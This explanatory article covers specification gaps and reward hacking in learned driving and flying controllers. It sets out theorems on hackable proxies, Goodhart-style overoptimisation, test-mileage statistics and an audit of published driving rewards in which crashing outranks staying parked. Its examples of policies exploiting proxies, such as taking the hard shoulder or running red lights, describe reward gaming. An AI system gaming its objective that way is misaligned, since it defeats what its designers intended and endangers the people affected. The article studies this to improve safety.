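# Specification gaps in learned controllers for road vehicles and aircraft

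## How a driving or flying policy is told what to do

A learned controller is software that drives a car or flies an aircraft using a function that engineers trained rather than wrote by hand. Researchers call this function a policy. It takes in observations (camera images, speed, altitude, the positions of other traffic) and returns the vehicle's next action, such as a steering angle for a car or a movement of the elevator on an aircraft's tail. A policy may do the whole job or only part of it, such as choosing a path that conventional code then follows.

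Engineers cannot write "drive safely" directly into a policy, so they write down something measurable, use an algorithm to adjust the policy until the measure improves, and test the result. A specification gap is a difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour that the written objective, reward, rule or test calls for. Hand-written software can have such gaps too, and one contributed to an airliner overrunning the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Training adds an algorithm that searches for whatever scores well, including behaviour the designers never thought of.

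### Imitation, reward and tests

Engineers specify what a policy should do through an imitation objective, a reward function, or test scenarios with pass criteria. Many projects use more than one.

In imitation learning (IL), engineers collect recordings of people driving or flying and train the policy to reproduce them. The simplest objective is an average error:

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

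Imitation training compares the policy $\pi$ with a human at each of $N$ recorded moments. The loss uses the squared difference between the action $\pi$ would take given the observation $o_i$ and the human's action $a_i$. For a car, $a_i$ might be the steering angle and pedal position; for a landing aircraft, it might be the pilot's stick and throttle inputs. The loss has no term for collisions, red lights or hard landings. It treats the recorded behaviour as correct, so the policy learns the demonstrators' bad habits along with their skill. A two-degree steering error also adds the same amount to the loss on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist.

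Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error and needs no demonstrations. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a formula called the reward function scores each step. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard notation. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of positions, speeds and actions over a stretch of time. The reward function $R$ gives a number to each transition from one state $s_t$ to the next, and the sum over the whole drive or flight is the return:

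$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The policy's overall score $J(\pi)$ is its expected return, the average return over the drives it would produce from some spread of starting situations. Training is designed only to maximise $J$. Control engineers use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it a cost, so much of what follows also applies to hand-built planners.

Suppose a car's reward function subtracts 1 point for every second on the road and 100 points for a crash. Waiting 30 seconds at a red light loses 30 points. If driving through the light carries a 1 per cent risk of a crash, it loses 1 point on average, so training favours a policy that runs the light. Adding a 20-point penalty for running a red light does not change this, because the average loss of 21 points is still less than 30. The designer accounted for red lights but set the penalty too low. A landing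 reward that scores only the distance from the aim point has a simpler gap, because an aircraft that lands on the right spot gets full marks even if the impact breaks its landing gear.

The reward formula is a proxy for a true objective that nobody can write in full. Knox and colleagues give several reasons why such a formula is hard to write for driving. The designer has to measure many attributes, including progress, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear and passenger comfort, and combine them into a single number. The result affects pedestrians, residents, regulators and manufacturers as well as passengers, and the right weights may differ between regions. Knox and colleagues also found no research on how to measure how well a formula serves all these people. Much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at its end, which slows learning and tempts designers to use reward shaping,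 which is extra reward for behaving in a certain way, such as keeping to the lane centre.

Tests are also part of the specification, because engineers release the version of a policy that passes them. If a suite of 500 simulated junctions checks only for collisions, a car that runs red lights when nobody is coming will pass. A landing test might require touchdown inside a marked zone in crosswinds of up to 15 knots, and a policy could pass it without ever having flown in a tailwind.

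Tests also differ in whether they let mistakes accumulate. An open-loop test compares the policy's plan with a recording, then moves to the next recorded moment whatever the policy proposed. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change the situation it faces next. Suppose a driving policy steers 5 centimetres too far left at every step. The open-loop test puts the car back on the human driver's line each time, so the measured error stays at 5 centimetres. In the closed-loop test the errors add up, and after 40 steps the car is 2 metres off that line. Engineers can miss the same fault in a landing policy if they check it only against recorded descents, which restore the correct altitude at each moment, and never fly it in a simulator.

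### Four causes of one red-light violation

Suppose a robotaxi drives through a red light at an empty junction. A video cannot show why it did so, and the possible causes require different repairs.

Engineers would probably look first at the log of the car's perception software. If the camera frame shows a red lamp and the log records it as green or omits it, the cause was a perception error. They can confirm this by replaying the scene with the label corrected and checking that the car now stops. This check is getting harder. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) reviews the field's move from modular pipelines, where separate modules pass results to each other, to end-to-end systems, where learning extends to planning the car's motion. An end-to-end network may have no "light is red" label to inspect. Engineers then have to alter the image, for example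 by brightening the lamp, and see whether the car's behaviour changes.

In an ordinary software fault, by contrast, the code departs from its own design. For example, the policy outputs "brake", but a timing bug loses the command before it reaches the brakes. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, describe a real case from the first Gulf War, in which a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers. The battery failed partly because a number conversion in its software lost precision over time. A correct implementation of the same design would not have lost that precision.

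If perception was right and the code ran as designed, engineers still need to check how the written objective scores the event. They can compute the expected return for driving through the junction and for stopping, starting from the moment before the car reaches it. They need to average over many simulated runs, since a single run may avoid the crash penalty by luck.

If stopping scores higher, the objective was sound and the policy failed to generalise, meaning it did not carry what it learned over to a new situation. The evidence for this would be stronger if the car stopped reliably at the kinds of light in its training data but failed to stop at an unfamiliar kind, such as lights mounted sideways. Adding examples of those lights and retraining with the same objective should then fix the problem.

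If driving through a red light scores at least as high as stopping, the objective has a specification gap, and more training on the same objective will not close it. A pure imitation policy has no return to compute, so engineers have to check the recordings instead. If the human drivers often rolled through lights that had just turned red, a policy that does the same will have a low error. Road-safety standards have a related category called "insufficiency of specification".

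These causes can occur together. If the car fails at sideways lights and no test scenario contained one, the policy failed to generalise, and a gap in the test suite allowed the failure to reach the street.

### The Warsaw overrun of 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. Engineers had written the aircraft's braking conditions by hand, and it carried no learned software, so the specification gap is unusually easy to see.

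An airliner slows after touchdown with ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift), reverse thrust and wheel brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deploy in flight could be catastrophic, so the designers intended to keep them locked until the aircraft was on the ground. Software needs a measurable condition to represent "on the ground". On this aircraft, the spoilers extended if either a load of at least 6,300 kilograms had compressed the shock absorber on each main landing gear, or the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers depended on the shock absorbers alone. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, based on wheel speed. The pilots could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers.

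The crew had heard reports of wind shear and added speed. The wind turned out to be a tailwind, and at a height of 50 feet the aircraft was nearly 30 knots above its reference speed for landing. The pilots had banked it to the right against an expected crosswind, so the right gear touched down alone, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings were still carrying most of the weight, and the tyres slid on the flooded surface without spinning up, so neither condition for "on the ground" was met. The spoilers and reversers began to work only when the left gear touched down, nine seconds after the right and 1,525 metres along the runway, and the aircraft ran off the runway at 72 knots.

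Hawkins and colleagues point out that the software met its specification. The high-level requirement, no deployment until the aircraft is on the ground, was also valid. The problem was in the detailed conditions engineers had derived from that requirement, which matched it in ordinary landings but not in this one.

It is less clear how much the gap affected the outcome. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) modelled the landing numerically, estimating some parameters from his own experience, and removed one factor at a time. With the braking logic of the Airbus A330 and A340, which needed only one main gear and the nose gear on the ground, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just within the 2,830 metres he takes as available. It would also have stopped after about 2,225 metres if the crew had kept to the airline's limits for airspeed and tailwind,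 or after about 2,350 metres if the tyres had not been sliding on water. Polish investigators ranked the crew's decisions first among the causes and the braking design as a contributing factor. The accident is therefore strong evidence that software can meet its written conditions without achieving their purpose, but weaker evidence that the conditions alone caused the deaths.

Leyman also found that the braking logic would work at up to 23 knots above normal approach speed. The airline's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots, while the manufacturer's manual allowed 15. He judged the airline's 3-knot margin insufficient in gusty weather.

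The pattern seems to be general in conventional flight software. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, concluded that essentially all its failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. His evidence was limited to anecdote and reports of failures serious enough to cause an incident, because the companies do not publish internal data. Rushby calls software correct if it meets its written requirements, and perfect if it meets the requirements as they should have been. Software with a specification gap can therefore be correct in his sense and still be far from perfect.

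Specification gaps are harder to find by inspection in a learned policy. Anyone who read the A320's braking conditions could ask what would happen in a one-wheeled landing on a flooded runway. A reward function is just as readable, but the behaviour it produces is encoded in a large set of fitted numbers, so engineers mostly discover it by running the policy.

### Where learned controllers operate in late 2026

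Robotaxis are the largest use of driverless vehicles on public roads. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, was running a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Its fleet stood at roughly 4,000 cars in October, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the company wants five times as many by the end of 2027. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 51,000 a day, so a situation that comes up once in a million rides would come up in California about every 20 days. These counts do not show how much of each car's driving is learned. Driver-assistance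 systems in private cars also use learned components, but a human driver remains responsible.

Research groups and armed forces have flown learned policies on experimental and military aircraft and on small drones. Passenger aircraft are regulated more strictly. Rushby writes that regulators require a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which engineers commonly read as about one in a billion per flight-hour. For the most critical software, the DO-178B guidelines he discusses list 66 objectives and require engineers to trace each requirement through to code and tests. A trained network fits these guidelines poorly because no particular group of its parameters implements a particular requirement.

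Driving and flying differ as tasks as well as in how they are approved. An airliner mostly flies a path assigned by air traffic control, in airspace where controllers keep aircraft apart, and an engineer can specify much of a landing in numbers. City driving depends partly on custom. Drivers edge into a junction to claim a gap, cross a solid line to get round a parked van, or wait for a pedestrian who then waves them on, and no traffic code fully covers what they should do. Knox and colleagues note that values and driving culture can differ substantially between regions, so the ideal reward might have to vary by region too.

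## What can be proved about imperfect objectives and finite tests

If nobody can write down the full objective for city driving, engineers have to train on a partly wrong one and rely on tests to catch the resulting errors. Researchers have proved some results about how far training on a flawed reward can move a controller from the intended behavior, and a simple statistical calculation shows the most that engineers can conclude from tests without a failure. All of these results rest on assumptions that real cars and aircraft only partly meet.

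### Return as a weighted average

The proofs about rewards describe a policy by how often it does each thing. Suppose someone logs a car over many drives and works out what share of its time it spends in each situation $s$ taking each action $a$. That table of shares is the policy's occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition equivalent to

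$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(p_0+\gamma p_1+\gamma^2 p_2+\cdots\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the car is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at time step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later moments less weight, while $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. The policy's return is then the average reward, weighted by those shares:

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

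A car that spends 90 per cent of its time cruising, at 2 points a step, and 10 per cent waiting, at −1 point, has an average return of 1.7 points a step. Training can change these shares of time but not the rewards, so the return is a linear function of the shares. Below, $R$ is the true reward and $\tilde R$ is the proxy.

### Why almost any proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an engineer can raise the proxy with no risk of lowering the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if there are policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with

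$$J(\pi_1,\tilde R) > J(\pi_2,\tilde R) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_1,R) < J(\pi_2,R)$$

Moving from $\pi_2$ to $\pi_1$ then looks like progress and makes the driving worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their main theorem covers any collection of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. Over such a collection, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that gives every policy the same return is safe but gives a learner nothing to optimize, so the only useful safe proxy is one that ranks every policy correctly.

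Suppose the true reward is progress minus twice the number of jolts the passengers feel, but the designer's proxy is progress minus the number of jolts. A change in driving that adds 3 units of progress and 2 jolts raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. Because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, any error in the relative weights leaves some direction of change that raises one return and lowers the other. An open set of policies allows small changes in every direction, so it includes changes that raise the proxy return and lower the true return. The same is true of the policies with nearly the best proxy return, because they also contain an open set.

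Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Positions and speeds on a road are continuous, so the theorem strictly applies only to a simplified model of driving. A network with a limited number of parameters may also be unable to make every small change in its action probabilities. Its possible policies may then form an infinite collection without an open set, a case the paper treats incompletely.

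The result is milder when engineers choose from a finite list of policies, such as six finished versions. Skalse and colleagues proved that every such list has a useful proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Their example is a household robot that earns one point of true reward for each of three rooms it cleans. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable. If it leaves out the bedroom as well, the robot scores more for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected this theorem, which fails if the policies' occupancy measures all lie on one line. The theorem proves only that an unhackable proxy exists, and an engineer would need to know the true reward to find it.

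Even with a perfect reward, a simulator with slightly wrong tyre friction could rank two policies in the opposite order from the real road. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, and gives a counterexample showing that limiting the choice to a finite list of policies does not guarantee their absence.

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A pair of policies can make a reward hackable even if their true returns differ only slightly, or if training would never produce either of them. The theorem does, however, rule out certifying a reward formula as safe without limiting which policies training can reach or how hard it optimises.

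### Comparing a policy with the driving it started from

Laidlaw and colleagues begin with how designers come up with proxies. A designer pictures ordinary traffic, notices that higher speeds usually go with shorter journeys, and rewards speed. The proxy only has to make sense for the driving the designer had in mind. They therefore fix a base policy, such as typical human driving, and call $\tilde R$ an $r$-correlated proxy if its scores have a correlation $r>0$ with the true reward over the situations and actions of that base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

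$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Under the less strict definition, a trained car that drives slightly better than its base policy but far worse than intended has not hacked its reward, though it still has a specification gap.

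The correlation between the proxy and the true reward can break down when the proxy is optimised. In a small example, a controller chooses one of three driving styles for each motorway trip. Brisk driving scores 25 on the proxy and 10 on the true reward, slow driving scores 15 and 4, and overtaking on the hard shoulder scores 30 and −50. The base policy drives briskly on half its trips, slowly on the other half, and never uses the shoulder, so it averages 20 on the proxy and 7 on the true reward. Because it uses only two styles, and the one with the higher proxy score also has the higher true reward, the correlation is perfect ($r=1$). Optimising the proxy nevertheless leads the controller to use the shoulder, which has the highest proxy score, and the average true reward drops from 7 to −50.

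Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a lower bound on how a new policy $\pi$ will do on the true reward:

$$\Delta\ \ge\ \frac{\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}}{r}$$

On the left, $\Delta$ is the gain in true reward over the base policy, in units of $\sigma_R$, the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. On the right, $\tilde\Delta$ is the gain in proxy reward in its own standard deviations, $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. The square root is a penalty for behaving differently from the base policy. It grows with $D$, the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, which compares each share under the new policy with the same share under the base policy:

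$$D=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\text{new share}-\text{base share})^2}{\text{base share}}$$

The theorem holds only if $\pi$ never does anything that the base policy never does.

For the policy that always takes the shoulder, the shoulder's share of trips goes from 0 to 1. Its term in the sum is $(1-0)^2/0$, so the divergence is infinite. But $r=1$ makes the factor $1-r^2$ zero, and zero times infinity is undefined, so the theorem's condition, rather than the size of the penalty, excludes the shoulder here. For training, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a penalty weight of $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. An engineer who measured a perfect correlation in the logs would set that weight to zero and, without enforcing the condition separately, would leave the optimiser free to take the shoulder.

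Suppose the base policy uses the shoulder on one trip in 1,000 and splits the other trips evenly. The correlation falls to 0.82, the divergence for the shoulder policy becomes 999, and the theorem gives usable numbers. The last two columns are in standard deviations of the true reward.

| New policy | Proxy score | True score | Lower bound on change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brisk | 25 | 10 | +0.52 | +0.87 |
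| Always slow | 15 | 4 | −1.91 | −0.84 |
| Always shoulder | 30 | −50 | −19.4 | −16.3 |

Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound now selects brisk driving and guarantees an improvement. The engineer could reach this result only because the data included the rare bad trip and its true score. A log of 1,000 trips by this base policy has a 37 per cent chance of containing no shoulder trip.

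The bound can also be too cautious. If the base policy never swerves onto the shoulder to avoid a stopped lorry, the theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that does. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where the lower bound never rises above zero, even though a better policy exists that uses only behaviour the base policy already shows. Maximising the bound in those cases would still prevent hacking, but might leave the engineers with the policy they started from.

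Developers of language models usually penalise a policy instead when its individual actions differ from the base policy's, which is easier to compute. In driving, small steering differences can add up until the car reaches parts of the road the base policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for almost any penalty of this kind there is an environment in which the penalised score goes up while the true reward goes down.

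### When more training starts to hurt

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy can raise the true reward at first and lower it later.

The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction through this solid, and training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, training at first raises both rewards. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can go no further in that direction. Training then moves it along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

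A two-dimensional example illustrates this. Suppose the proxy is twice the distance covered plus the number of overtakes, while the true reward is twice the distance minus the number of overtakes, because each overtake carries a risk. The angle between the two reward vectors is 53 degrees. Starting from zero, training adds 2 units of distance for each overtake until traffic caps the distance at 2 units. The proxy is then 5 and the true reward is 3. After that, only the overtakes can increase, and two more raise the proxy to 7 and lower the true reward to 1.

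Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn rewards. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The experiments did not involve vehicles, and a careful engineer does not choose a reward at random, so the figure is not an estimate of how often driving policies would suffer the same drop.

They also derived a rule for when to stop training. If the engineer knows that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most $\theta$, training should end once the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance through the solid falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the overtaking example, that threshold is 0.8 × 2.24, or about 1.79. The proxy reward rises by 2.24 per unit on the first stretch and only 1 on the second, so training ends at the face, where the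 true reward is highest.

The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it reduced the true reward by between 10 and 44 per cent on average, depending on the type of world. The reduction is large because the rule has to prevent a drop for every possible true reward within the angle $\theta$, and most of those would have kept rising. If the engineer guesses too small an angle, the guarantee no longer holds. Estimating the angle for a real car would require a separate way of scoring the true reward, such as expert judgement.

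### What a clean test record shows

Tests avoid the need to know the true reward in full, since engineers only have to recognise a failure when they see one. Suppose a car has a fixed probability $p$ of failing in each mile, and the miles are independent. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For a bound with 95 per cent confidence, one finds the value of $p$ at which a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely:

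$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3 \;\Rightarrow\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a controller's true failure rate were higher than about $3/n$, it would pass $n$ independent tests without a failure less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for the failure rate $p$, using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The rule applies equally to junctions and landings. For example, a car that passes 500 independent simulated junctions without a collision may still crash at about one in 167.

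In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the exact form of this calculation to American roads. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a car would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

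These are minimum distances. One death during the test raises the requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement, and objects that the bell curve behind it is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters little for this figure, because about 44 deaths would be expected over that distance. The blog Driverless Future notes that RAND counts deaths, though one crash can kill several people. On the blog's figures, counting fatal crashes instead would raise the required mileage by about 9 per cent.

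Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars, driving nonstop at RAND's assumed speed, would cover 275 million miles in under four months and 8.8 billion in about ten years. But most of those miles come after release, when passengers and pedestrians are already exposed to whatever the tests missed. Demonstrating aviation's figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take much longer, because it requires 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft.

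### What the mileage count hides

The formula treats every mile as an independent draw from the same mixture of conditions. If a car drives through the same junction 1,000 times in similar weather, the later passes add little evidence, because a policy that has handled the junction before will probably handle it again. The effective number of trials may therefore be far smaller than the number of miles.

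The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 1 per cent of those 275 million clean miles were in snow, the rule of three would give a limit for snow alone of about 109 deaths per 100 million miles, 100 times the average human rate. If the fleet never drove in snow, the record gives no limit for snow.

Choosing a version because it passed the test causes a further problem. If 20 bad versions of a policy each have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean test, and their results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. An engineer who releases that one and quotes the rule of three would claim far more confidence than the test supports, so the final test must play no part in choosing the policy.

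A software change creates a new policy with its own failure rate. If a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and the company retrains the policy every month, no version collects enough miles to show a death rate below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human figure. Miles driven by earlier versions still provide some evidence if the new version behaves identically in most situations. Engineers can replay old recordings through both versions to see where their actions differ. With hand-written code, they can often trace which behaviour an edit can affect. Retraining may change any of a network's parameters, so agreement on the recordings doesn't show that the versions agree in other situations.

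*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, describes the best case for mileage evidence as "invariance of everything", in which all the evidence remains relevant. Its author and colleagues reworked RAND's problem by asking how much confidence driving adds to what engineers already had. They consider this more realistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions.

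Suppose earlier evidence makes engineers 90 per cent confident that a car's rate is 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and leaves a 10 per cent chance that it is 5. After 50 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of the higher rate to 1.2 per cent. The rule of three, applied to the same miles alone, could only rule out rates above 6. The stronger conclusion depends on the initial 90 per cent, which has to come from other evidence. After retraining the controller, the engineers would have to raise the 1.2 per cent back towards 10, or higher if retraining could have introduced new faults.

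## Audits of published reward functions for driving

Knox and colleagues examined how bad researchers' actual reward functions are, which the theorems about proxies don't establish. They collected published formulas and calculated what each would award for a few simple drives. Their sample included all 13 papers on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find in top robotics and machine-learning venues, plus six from respected venues that focus on driving. The 19 papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe academic research of that period and not the software in today's robotaxis.

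The auditors chose ten of the papers for closer study and said the choice was arbitrary. Only one fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive. For the other nine, the auditors had to write to the researchers for the missing details.

### Eight checks

The audit applies eight checks to each reward function. Failing any of the first five means the function has a fault, and failing any of the last three is a warning of a possible fault.

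| Check | Driving example |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. |
| 2. Wrong order of preference | People would rather leave a car parked than ride in it to a certain crash, but the reward ranks the crash higher. |
| 3. Wrong tolerance of risk | The reward favours driving over staying parked even at a crash rate that no regulator would accept. |
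| 4. Learnable loophole | A car that earns points for progress drives in circles and never arrives. |
| 5. Missing attribute | A reward for progress that ignores passengers permits violent acceleration and braking. |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs charge the car twice for the same dent. |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | A designer adjusts the weights until the car drives well in one simulated town, then uses them elsewhere. |
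| 8. Incomplete description | A paper gives a penalty per time step but omits the length of a step, so nobody can work out what a minute's wait costs. |

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and considered two more to be arguable cases. The reward functions rewarded overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised leaving the lane centre, turning the steering wheel or having the turn signal on.

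Shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning, can be done without changing which drive ranks highest. One established method gives every situation a score, such as closeness to the destination, and adds each change in that score to the car's reward. If the score drops to zero whenever a drive ends and later rewards count in full, these additions have the same total over any complete drive from a given start. A car gains no extra reward by circling back to where it was. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none separated it from the true reward or guaranteed that it left the highest-ranked drive unchanged. Only one discussed the harm shaping can do. Jaritz and colleagues, who trained a car in a racing game, noted that it missed the best racing line partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

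All ten rewards also lacked at least one attribute that the auditors considered necessary, such as fuel use or passenger experience. This count depends heavily on judgement, since there is no agreed list of necessary attributes. Adding an attribute is also difficult. If a reward scores the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would much prefer the second.

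### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten formulas; collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return than the parked car.

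One of the seven was the reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, an open driving simulator. It pays 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points if the car ends up fully in the opposite lane and, as the audit records it, at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a 1 km route at 60 km/h, the three returns are:

- crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501
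- stay parked: 0
- arrive safely: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

The crash costs about as much as losing 2 metres of progress.

These figures depend on assumptions about speed, route length and how well the car drives before the crash, but in all seven formulas the first half of the trip earned at least four times the crash penalty. The auditors added up rewards without discounting, whereas nearly all the papers discounted later rewards in training, but this does not change the ranking. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a trip that ends in a crash still earns about 160 points under the CARLA reward, compared with zero for a parked car.

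A penalty for waiting can outweigh the penalty for a certain crash, as well as the small risk in the earlier red-light example. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car whose only path is blocked. One of the audited formulas deducts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so driving into the obstacle loses fewer points than waiting if the wait would last more than 10 seconds.

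### How much risk a reward accepts

The two remaining formulas ranked the parked car above the crash. To find out how much risk they would accept, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a 10 km trip is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −100. Then $p=0.5$, which means one successful trip for every crash. The successful trip covers 10 km and the other covers 5 km before the crash, so the reward accepts one crash per 15 km. In general,

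$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

For driving to score better than staying parked only when the car crashes at most once per million km, the break-even point would have to be 99,999.5 successful trips per crash. When staying parked scores 0, the break-even point equals the size of the crash penalty divided by the value of a successful trip. A crash would therefore have to score about −10 million, which is 100,000 times the −100 that might have looked like a reasonable penalty.

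Both formulas failed this check by a wide margin. Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross junctions with hidden traffic, and their reward gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for success. This makes $p$ about 0.83, or one crash in every six attempts. The stricter reward, by Cai and colleagues, was for driving through crowds and accepts one crash in about 26 trips of 40 metres each, or one per 1.02 km. (The audit prints a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, but its own formula gives about −2,342, which is the value that matches the published result.)

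For comparison, the auditors estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has a collision by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often. The comparison is loose, because human drivers cover many easy kilometres and these cars were learning short, difficult manoeuvres. One of the rewards was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But a car that crashed in one of every 26 attempts to pass through a crowd would still be unacceptable.

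### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from moving?

One objection is that nobody could train a car with a crash score of −10 million. A new policy that crashes on one trip in 100 would average about −100,000 per trip, so training would correctly favour staying parked, and the car would get no practice.

*DriveMind* (2025) describes two earlier methods whose only reward was a penalty for collisions, and training in simulators led to cars that barely moved. Those rewards gave no credit for progress, so the results are little evidence about the effect of the penalty's size. The paper also describes a more relevant reward, in which large safety penalties dominated and the driving was often overly cautious. Some designers penalise excessive caution as well. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, combines a large collision penalty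 with a penalty for unnecessary stops.

Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a lower crash penalty and raise it as the car improves. In the 10 km example, a policy that crashes on one trip in 100 still gains from driving if the penalty is below 9,900. Once it crashes on only one trip in 100,000, the penalty can rise to almost 10 million. The lower penalties are a form of shaping that ends before training does, so the final objective is the intended one. This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it in the audit and list a demonstration as future work.

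They also suggest expressing every term of the reward in money to avoid arbitrary weights. American transport officials already valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Pricing alone would not make a reward strict enough, though. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 and deaths are the only cost, driving breaks even at one death per 5.8 million km, about 25 times the rate for human drivers in America in 2013. The indifference check compares driving with not travelling at all, but most passengers could take a car with a human driver instead.

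### Tuning rewards by trial and error

The research teams behind eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used some form of trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms, then repeated the process until they were satisfied.

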